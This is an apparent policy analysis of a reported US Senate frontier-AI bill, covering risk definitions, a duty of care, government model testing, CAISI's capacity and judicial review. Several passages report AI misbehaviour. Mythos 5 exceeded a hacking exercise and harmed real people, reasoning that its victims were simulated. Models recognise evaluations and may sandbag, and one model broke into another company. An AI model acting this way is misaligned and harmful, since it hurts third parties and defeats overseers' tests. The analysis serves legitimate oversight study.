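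OpenAI's list of risks is closer to Cantwell's than to Cruz's. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, names cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, progress in recursive self-improvement, and loss of control. OpenAI was reportedly the company most supportive of the Senate talks, so industry opposition cannot easily explain a narrow list.

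For comparison, SB 53 spells its risks out. A catastrophic risk there is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
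- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful federal activity, harm that the model did not materially contribute to, and falls in share prices. The early version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, but the figure of 50 has spread. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, repeats both that figure and the $1 billion.

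California's law covers cyberattacks narrowly. One item includes an attack on a power grid by a model acting with no meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step does not fit that item, and the item on expert help mentions only weapons. Cantwell's September test of whether a model could "enable sophisticated cyberattacks" would cover both kinds of attack.

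A blocking power limited to biological and nuclear threats would leave Commerce relying on export controls again in a case like Fable's. Adding cyberattacks to the list would fix this, but it would also make the bill apply much more often, because programmers use the same skills to find flaws and to repair them.

### Loss of control and models that stay inside the company

Loss of control means that a model acts in ways its developer or user did not want and cannot easily stop, whereas weapons scenarios involve a person with bad intentions using a model as a tool. Klobuchar's phrase "greatest risks" could easily include loss of control, but Cruz's words would cover it only if the model produced a biological or nuclear threat.

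Whether the draft would cover an incident like the July break-in at Hugging Face depends on its wording. OpenAI was testing the model at the time, so an order blocking its release would have applied only later, if at all. As Rozen describes the draft, companies would have to design their "products" to prevent catastrophic risks, auditors would test "products", and the government could block a "release". If the statute used those terms, a developer could argue that a model it uses only for its own research is neither a product nor released. The duty of care might still apply, since the victim of the break-in was another company, but only if the text extended the duty to development and testing.

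SB 53 handles this better in one respect, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Large developers must explain how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments, by default every three months.

Its incident reporting rules are much weaker. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that uses deception to subvert the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer would probably not have to report a model that broke into another company's computers without deceiving the developer or hurting anyone. Late amendments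 narrowed certain categories of incident to those that result in actual harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

On 16 September, during the Senate talks, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations complained to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a later House discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would have government evaluators test models before both kinds of deployment.

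The case for including internal use seems strong to anyone who takes loss of control seriously, because a developer may run its most capable model for months before selling it. But government oversight would then extend into ordinary research, where developers constantly start, change and abandon models. For someone worried only about terrorists, it makes more sense to intervene at release, although thieves could still steal the weights of an unreleased model.

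### Open-weight and foreign models

It is unclear from reports on the draft whether it would cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This matters more for a blocking power than for most other rules, because officials can stop an open-weight release only before the developer uploads the files. Afterwards, other people have copies, and an order against the developer will not retrieve them.

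Exempting open-weight models would let a developer escape a block by giving its model away. The 2025 Senate bill avoided this by expressly including open-source release among the deployments it would prohibit unless the developer complied. Cantwell prefers specialized open-source standards that reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse and give developers clear guidance. She does not explain in her outline how they would differ from the standards for other models.

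It is just as unclear whether the draft would cover foreign developers. Rozen named only American companies, but in sentences that were about American companies, so this doesn't show that the draft excludes foreign ones. The federal proposal that Rijo describes covers anyone "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" who trains a large enough model, which would include many foreign firms that do business with Americans.

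The definition could easily include foreign developers, but a block would be harder to enforce against them, because a company in Beijing with no American office could ignore a US order. The government would probably have to direct the order at American businesses that host the model's weights or sell access to it, and none of the reports mentions duties for those businesses. Without such duties, American customers could keep using a foreign model that officials would have blocked if an American company had built it.

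## The duty of care and the power to request proof

The draft would first require developers within its scope to make preventing catastrophic risks a goal of product design, according to a Senate aide cited by Rozen. The commerce secretary could later request proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, and would decide whether its answer was good enough. Rozen's sources said almost nothing about how companies would answer or how the secretary would decide.

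### From the design duty to the secretary's decision

Taken literally, a duty to design with a particular goal is weak, because a developer can have the right goal and pursue it badly. A duty to take the "reasonable steps to prevent harm" that Rozen mentions alongside the proof request would be stricter, because officials could ask whether the developer had done enough. It would also be broader, because most harms are not catastrophic. Both phrases may loosely describe the same clause.

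The headline on Rozen's first article refers to "known major risks", but the article itself does not mention a limit to known risks. If the draft contains that limit, a developer could reduce its obligations by not looking for risks. A duty to assess and report serious risks, which only KFGO mentions, would prevent this by requiring the developer to look for them and disclose them without waiting for the secretary to ask. KFGO's item does not specify who would receive the reports, how often they would be due or what makes a risk serious.

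Nobody has reported what would trigger a proof request. The secretary might be able to send one at any time, only after a warning sign, or before every release. The deadline for responding and any penalty for ignoring a request are also unknown. Without a penalty, a developer could presumably refuse, much as it can stay out of the voluntary review in Trump's June order.

The timing of the request probably matters most. If proof were due before release, the developer could lose sales by giving a slow or weak answer, so it would have a strong reason to cooperate. If the secretary could ask only after release, people would already be using the model. Tying the request to a release would also leave out models that a developer keeps for itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal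 model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos.

A useful answer would contain trade secrets, such as training methods and test results for unreleased models. No account of the draft mentions confidentiality, but existing law would offer a little protection. Agencies can withhold confidential business information from people who request government records, and officials who leak trade secrets commit a crime. Knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government is also a crime, so a developer that lied to the secretary would risk prosecution even if the draft had no penalty of its own, though an accurate but selective answer would be much harder to punish.

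Rozen wrote that Reuters could not immediately determine what would qualify as "reasonable" in the secretary's decision. It is also unknown who at Commerce would read the answer, how convincing it would have to be, and whether the department's silence would count as approval. A secretary who doubted an answer could send auditors to test the model, and the government could presumably use its power to block a release.

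### What negligence law means by reasonable care

The term "duty of care" comes from negligence law, which deals with harm caused by carelessness. Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused them actual harm. Drivers, for example, owe a duty of care to pedestrians. But a driver who keeps to the speed limit, watches the road and still hits a child who runs out between parked cars may not have been negligent, because the law requires only reasonable care.

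A court applies this standard after the harm. By then it knows what went wrong, and it can order both sides to hand over documents and have witnesses questioned under oath. The injured person has to prove that the other side was careless. Under the draft, an official would ask for proof before any harm occurs, and the developer would have to show that it had been careful. The official would have no accident to investigate and would be judging a prediction about harm.

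Courts have an easier task because they judge after the harm has happened, but they are a poor protection against catastrophes. A company that caused $50 billion in damage might be able to pay only a fraction of it, which gives it little financial reason to guard against the rest. Compensation also does nothing for people who have died. The argument for requesting proof of safety in advance therefore gets stronger as the possible harm gets worse.

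Congress could use both methods. On the October day Cantwell released her principles, a House Democrat circulated draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The reports on the Senate draft leave open whether victims could sue a developer for breaching its duty of care or only the government could enforce that duty.

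### Weighing the cost of a precaution

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge. The barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore, and a federal appeals court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if

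B < P × L.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so in practice P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

Suppose a developer could spend $20 million a year on better safeguards against a harm that would cost $1 billion. If the safeguards cut the annual chance of the harm from 3% to 0.5%, they reduce the expected annual loss from $30 million to $5 million. That $25 million reduction exceeds the $20 million cost, so a reasonable developer has to buy them.

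Now suppose that spending another $10 million a year would cut the annual chance of a billion-dollar disaster from 0.5% to 0.1%. That would reduce expected damage by only $4 million a year, so under this test the developer can reasonably skip the spending and accept the 0.5% risk.

These calculations depend on knowing the probability of harm. The first set of safeguards removes five-sixths of the risk, and the developer needs to buy them only if the initial chance of harm is above 2.4%. At 2%, they would prevent about $16.7 million in expected harm, which is less than their price. Insurers can tell a 2% risk of a warehouse fire from a 3% risk because many warehouses have burned down. There is no such record of catastrophes caused by AI models, so a developer and a commerce secretary could each choose a defensible probability and disagree about whether the safeguards are required.

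The test has the reverse problem when the possible loss is enormous. For a harm of $1 trillion, the $20 million precaution is worth buying if it lowers the probability of harm by 1 in 50,000. Human extinction, counting 8 billion lives at $10 million each, would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so the precaution is worth buying if it lowers the probability by 1 in 4 billion, a change too small for anyone to detect. At those stakes almost any precaution passes the test, including never releasing the model. The developer could reply that B should include the benefits people would lose if it withheld the model, such as new medicines, but those benefits are about as hard to estimate.

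The formula is useful for moderate harms with a track record, but the draft is about severe harms without one. Applying it still requires a developer to write down its assumptions about cost, probability and loss, which an official can then question. But the secretary would mostly have to judge the quality of the developer's evidence and reasoning.

### Documents that could serve as proof

Large developers already write much of what a secretary might request, including safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. It is evidence that the company has a plan, but it does not show whether the plan was any good or whether the company followed it for a particular model.

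A risk report applies that kind of policy to the models a company has at a given time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) divides its argument about sabotage by the company's own models into numbered claims. The first is about what to expect given earlier models and training incentives, and the second about the results of the company's alignment tests. This makes the argument easier to check, since a critic can accept one claim and dispute another.

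METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did this with a different part of the February report. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to update the public version roughly as its revised review anticipated. A secretary could use the proof request in the same way, sending back an answer that might be right but lacked enough evidence. That would require staff who could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

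A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British regulators began requiring them for offshore oil installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. For a frontier model, the main claim might be that releasing it would not significantly help anyone build a biological weapon. The developer would support this with narrower claims, such as that its filters catch dangerous requests and that thieves cannot steal the weights, and give evidence for each. If the evidence about the filters turned out to be wrong, a reader could see which claims were no longer supported.

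All of these documents need updating to stay accurate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report Anthropic published that month, notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which are automated filters that screen for dangerous uses. The gap affected the company's assessment of known types of chemical and biological weapons. If the secretary had requested proof during those eleven months, Anthropic could have described its filters in good faith and been wrong. The draft would therefore need a duty to correct earlier answers, but nobody has reported one.

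### What METR found in Anthropic's August report

The August report also shows how much can depend on which version of a document an official sees. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when the company sees or expects its models' capabilities improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up.

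In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE reported. METR read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes that version's statement that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

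On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. The public report had understated the acceleration. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In the same week, according to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

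The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a secretary who read only the public report would have thought that Anthropic was still below its threshold, and would have learned only from the private version that the company might have passed it. A law against false statements would probably not have helped. For a proof request to work in a case like this, the secretary would need the right to see the company's internal documents.

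Confidentiality was the other difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could tell readers where redactions affected its conclusions, but readers still had to trust METR on a great deal. A developer should be more willing to show such evidence to officials who are legally bound to keep it secret. The public would then have to trust the secretary's judgment, which is harder when the secretary is a politician.

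Congress could get the evidence without a new statute. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena might work well for a single investigation, but a committee would have to decide to issue each one, whereas the draft would give a department a standing power to request proof.

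METR could not get a precise answer even with privileged access. Brinsa reports that most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but that a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October, and the results came out almost four months after the date of the July models. A secretary who wanted proof before a model's release would have to decide faster and accept similar uncertainty. The draft might not cover this risk, but evidence about biological and nuclear threats would raise many of the same problems.

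### Who decides what is reasonable

A developer that writes its own framework, chooses its own thresholds and measures its own models can easily present the result as proof of reasonable care. The coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to such arrangements in its letter of 16 September. The letter's main request bears directly on the Senate draft and the word "reasonable", though it does not name the draft or discuss the word. The signatories, who included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, wanted any law to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. They argued that tech companies had repeatedly shown they could not be trusted to make their own rules, and that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether AI companies were keeping even their own commitments.

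An official who accepts a company's safety report as proof, even a long and careful one, also accepts the company's choice of which risks to discuss. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd, for example, that Anthropic's August report left cyber risks out of its core threat models. Two months earlier, Commerce had forced Fable and Mythos off the market over a jailbreak related to hacking.

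Negligence law partly answers the objection, because courts do not let an industry define reasonable care for itself. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats without working radio receivers lost their barges in a storm that a weather broadcast would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied receivers, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution, and that courts must decide what care requires. A secretary could likewise reject an answer that merely described what other AI companies do. But the secretary would need enough independent expertise to know what else a developer could have done, and most of the people who know this best work for the developers.

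The case for a flexible standard is that a detailed one would quickly go out of date. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated: its models scored too close to the top for the tests to reveal much. If Congress had written those tests into a statute in February, by August developers would have had to run tests that were of little use to officials. Axios reported that in the same six months Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Congress rarely amends a technical law within six months. A duty to take reasonable steps becomes more demanding without amendment as models become more dangerous and better safeguards become available.

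These positions are closer than they look, because the coalition asked for the government to have the power to set standards, which does not require Congress to write them into the law. Congress could impose a general duty of care and have Commerce publish which risks an adequate answer must cover, which tests count, and how soon the developer must report a failure. Commerce could revise the list as models reached top scores on existing tests. A draft that worked this way would satisfy much of the coalition's main request. If the draft left "reasonable" undefined and let each company propose its own meaning, the objection would be hard to answer.

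Developers also have reason to want published criteria, because a secretary with an undefined standard could demand unbreakable safeguards from one company and accept a specific repair from another, much as officials changed their demands on Anthropic in June.

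## Government testing of models

The draft would let the Commerce Department send government auditors to test companies' products, so it would not have to take developers' word for whether their models met the published criteria. Klobuchar's description, that developers would "work with government experts to verify and test models", sounds more cooperative and would fit a law under which the two sides agreed on the tests beforehand. The power to send auditors uninvited would be stronger. Rozen's sources did not say what tests the auditors would run, at what stage, or who would employ them.

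### What auditors would need from a developer

An auditor who can only type prompts into the finished product learns about as much as a customer could. The auditor needs a version with the safeguards switched off to find out what someone could do with stolen weights or a successful jailbreak. Both versions would have been useful to officials in June, during the dispute over Fable. Testing for loss of control requires further access, including to records of the model's actions and of the reasoning it writes down as it works. A law that gave auditors access only to "products", the word in Rozen's account, might not give them much more than customers get.

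A developer might also refuse to allow testing. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a business if the owner refuses them entry, though they can get one without suspecting a crime. Auditors who tested a model remotely would not have to enter the developer's premises, so Congress could probably avoid much of this problem by requiring developers to provide remote access and fining those that didn't.

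Even a respected government tester can lose access when testing is voluntary. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test earlier Anthropic models before release, but Anthropic reportedly left it out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before its release. Under the draft bill, auditors would not need the developer's invitation.

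### CAISI's agreements, staff and money

CAISI is the most likely source of auditors, because the leading developers already let it test their models. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow government evaluation of models before and after public release, as well as related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta was not among the companies listed.

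CNN's Hadas Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House had the announcement deleted after a few days, telling CAISI that it would conflict with the executive order on voluntary review that Trump was about to sign. The White House also told CAISI to step back, stop communicating with the public and stay out of even interagency meetings. In July, however, Kessler told the House that analyzing models was CAISI's job. Either the restrictions had eased by then, or Commerce was publicly relying on an office that the White House had excluded from the discussion. The agreements apparently survived, since people in the industry were still citing them around the start of September as a reason to make CAISI the government's main point of contact.

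CAISI is also very small, with roughly 30 staff and less than $15 million in annual funding, according to CNN's Gold. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article on ABC News, put the funding at $10 million, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI. AISI has about three times as many staff. If all of CAISI's staff only tested models from the five companies with agreements, each company would get about six people.

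Outsiders know little about what CAISI has tested. Its predecessor and AISI jointly published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and CAISI later published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The May announcement concerned early access to three of the most powerful American models, but neither CNN nor Axios names them. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed.

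It has not kept a director for long either. In April Commerce hired Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, and reportedly pushed him out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology has since also served as acting director.

By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and was moving it closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), based on reporting by The Information, describes a plan for three of the center's senior officials to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce. In November two former officials told the Associated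 Press that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

This arrangement could cause trouble because the draft would give its powers to the commerce secretary. Lutnick could order a test under the statute while the people running it answered to Kratsios and Cairncross. Some critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump might give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but the critics' worry is harder to dismiss now that the center has stopped publishing, because outsiders would be unlikely to notice a change to its findings.

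Congress could protect CAISI by writing it into law. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* describes a bill from Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would authorize the center to develop voluntary standards and benchmarks with industry. The Commerce Committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it did not make it into that year's defense policy bill after a few Republican senators, including Cruz, resisted it.

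### The national laboratories and other testers

Cantwell wants scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories to test the most powerful models. Three of these laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain US nuclear weapons. Testers need to know the secret parts of weapon design to reliably tell dangerous answers about nuclear weapons from ones that only sound dangerous, and federal law restricts that knowledge to people with the right clearance. In 2025 Anthropic announced that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, had already helped it assess its models and build a filter for nuclear questions.

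The laboratories' advantage is smaller for loss of control, which has little to do with weapons secrets. They also belong to a different department, so the draft would need a way for the commerce secretary to borrow their scientists. Cantwell does not seem to see them as a replacement for CAISI, since her bill with Young would also create testbeds with the laboratories.

Some officials would prefer to route testing through the National Security Agency (NSA), whose director already decides which models count as "covered" under Trump's order. Others told CNN that only CAISI has the right staff, and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

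The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centers have secure facilities and cleared staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The extra step would take time, but the idea would suit the draft too, because Commerce could otherwise end up checking its own work by writing the criteria, running the tests and deciding whether to block a release.

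Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know a great deal about how AI agents misbehave, and they do not answer to a president or a commerce secretary. But they depend on developers for access, and they need developers' permission to publish some of their evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed. It is also difficult for anyone but the government to measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN.

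A statute could divide the testing by risk, with the laboratories testing for nuclear knowledge, private evaluators testing for loss of control, and CAISI managing the program. Thirty people might be enough to manage it but are almost certainly too few to do all the testing, at least if developers keep releasing models as often as they did in 2026.

### A trial with 153 novices

Cruz's main stated concern is biological and nuclear weapons, and the most direct way to measure how much a model helps is to give it to some people and withhold it from others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers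 randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. A virus commonly used in gene therapy substituted for a dangerous one. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Participants knew the goal of each task but got no protocol, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

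Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models made no significant difference to this main result.

This result does not establish that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models that cut novices' success rate by about three-quarters and with models that multiplied it by more than two and a half.

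Other measurements suggest that AI gave modest help. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. It got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks. Pooling the data, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, though the range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

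The trial was easier than real life because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to buy suspicious materials or join the steps into one project, but harder because they could not ask another person for help or study at home. It did not measure how much AI would help a trained biologist. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk.

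The models tested are also old by now. The trial used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others, and the results appeared almost six months after the laboratory work ended. A commerce secretary deciding on a release could not wait that long. The laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks, longer than both the 30-day maximum for a review under Trump's order and the 45 days of access in one rival bill.

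Auditors would therefore have to rely mostly on quicker tests, such as written questions about virology. Models already outscored experts on these tests when the trial took place, yet they gave novices only modest help in the laboratory. A secretary who relied on written scores alone might have blocked the 2025 models for a danger that was hard to detect in the laboratory. The trial should probably be repeated regularly on newer models to check how much the quick tests exaggerate. With any test, the secretary should ask how large an effect it could have missed.

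### When a model suspects a test

Tests of how a model chooses to behave are also less reliable because the model may notice them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. Some were weakening faster than expected, according to the accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to a Chinese press account of AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

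Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to try to measure how often its models act on the possibility that they are being tested, rather than just consider it. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, reports these figures and criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. If the awareness made Mythos 5.2 more careful, the audits made it look safer than it is.

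Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would behave dangerously in use. If a test would expose a dangerous model 80% of the time and never fail a safe one, a pass would lower the official's estimate to about 2%. But if a dangerous model usually recognized the test and behaved well, so that the test exposed it only 10% of the time, a pass would lower the estimate only to about 9%, even though the auditors' report might look identical.

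Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were degrading (Hobbhahn 2026, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*). Auditors can make their tests more realistic, or compare a model's behavior in tests with records of its behavior in ordinary use. The comparison is possible only after people have started using the model, at least inside the company, so a law that gave auditors access only shortly before release would make it harder.

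### The dangers that tests do catch

In the invented example, a safe model never fails, so a failed test would prove the model unsafe no matter how often it recognized tests. Real tests are less clear-cut, but an incident at AISI in July 2026 suggests that failures are still informative. AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and AISI ran it without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

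Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise testers to treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the scene as simulated. This advice seems right, because a model can do just as much damage when it wrongly concludes that its victims are simulated.

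The incident also showed that testing can be dangerous. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests in real time. It resumed most of its evaluations only around the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI had help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and a budget about eight times CAISI's. If Congress sent CAISI's staff to test unreleased models with the safeguards off, it would have to pay for comparable security or make developers provide it.

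A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less when the test measures what the model can do. A model that writes a working attack on a piece of software during a test has shown that it can write one, even if it suspected it was being tested. It could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, but auditors can look for that by comparing its test scores with its ordinary work. Cruz's list of biological and nuclear threats is largely about what models can do, so the auditors' results would be more trustworthy for his version of the bill than for one centered on loss of control.

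Auditors can also compare models, which would have helped in June. Before Commerce took Fable off the market, testers could have given Fable and other public models the same code to check Anthropic's claim that the others could find the same flaws. They could probably have done this within days.

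## Blocking a model and the role of the courts

Even if CAISI had made that comparison in June and found that Fable was more dangerous than its rivals, someone would still have had to decide whether to take it off the market, and a court might have had to decide whether that was lawful. The public accounts of the draft fit two designs. Under an order-first design, the government would order a developer not to release a model, and the developer could sue to lift the order. Under a court-first design, the developer could release the model unless the government persuaded a judge to issue an injunction.

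### The wording behind each design

Rozen's articles support both readings. The 11 September article first says the bill would involve federal courts "if the U.S. government wants to block" a release, which suggests that a judge would rule before the block. It later says companies could "challenge that decision in federal court", which suggests that the government would decide first and the company would then sue. The two claims came from partly different sources, who may have had different versions in mind.

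Punchbowl's later account, as Newsquawk summarizes it, mentions an "ongoing injunction power" for Commerce. Strictly speaking, only courts issue injunctions, so the phrase suggests that Commerce would have to ask a judge. But someone speaking loosely might call a stop order from the secretary an injunction, and the wording may also have changed as it passed through two news outlets. The September articles fit slightly better with a bill that lets the secretary issue an order first, while Punchbowl's phrase fits one that requires Commerce to go to court first, so the negotiators may have moved toward the courts in between.

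They had not settled the matter in mid-September, according to Rozen. Before the August recess, Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *It's the Final Countdown* had already listed government oversight among the issues lawmakers were still negotiating.

Under either design, a developer could release its model if officials did nothing, whereas a licensing system would require it to wait for approval. The voluntary review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 worked the same way. According to Lau and colleagues, a White House official insisted in July that "no such permission is required or granted".

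### How a court would review an order

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs most lawsuits against federal agencies. Under it, a court sets aside a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The judge checks whether the agency followed the law, looked at the relevant evidence and gave a sensible explanation, not whether it made the best decision.

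An agency can fail this test. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule that required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Regulators had concluded that the automatic belts would do little good, but they had not considered requiring airbags alone. A commerce secretary who blocked a model completely, without considering whether it could be released only to vetted customers or its filters could be fixed, could lose for a similar reason.

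The government would have the advantage on scientific questions, though. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that judges should generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its own expertise at the frontiers of science. A prediction about whether a model could help someone design a pathogen closely fits that description. It is unclear, however, how much deference Commerce would deserve while its testing center has only 30 staff.

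Courts also judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, so Commerce could not defend an order with new reasons after the developer sued. This rule would have mattered in June, when Anthropic complained of receiving only verbal evidence, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Anyone challenging the June letter therefore had to argue that Commerce had acted outside its legal powers. An order under the draft would be easier to challenge unless Congress copied that exemption.

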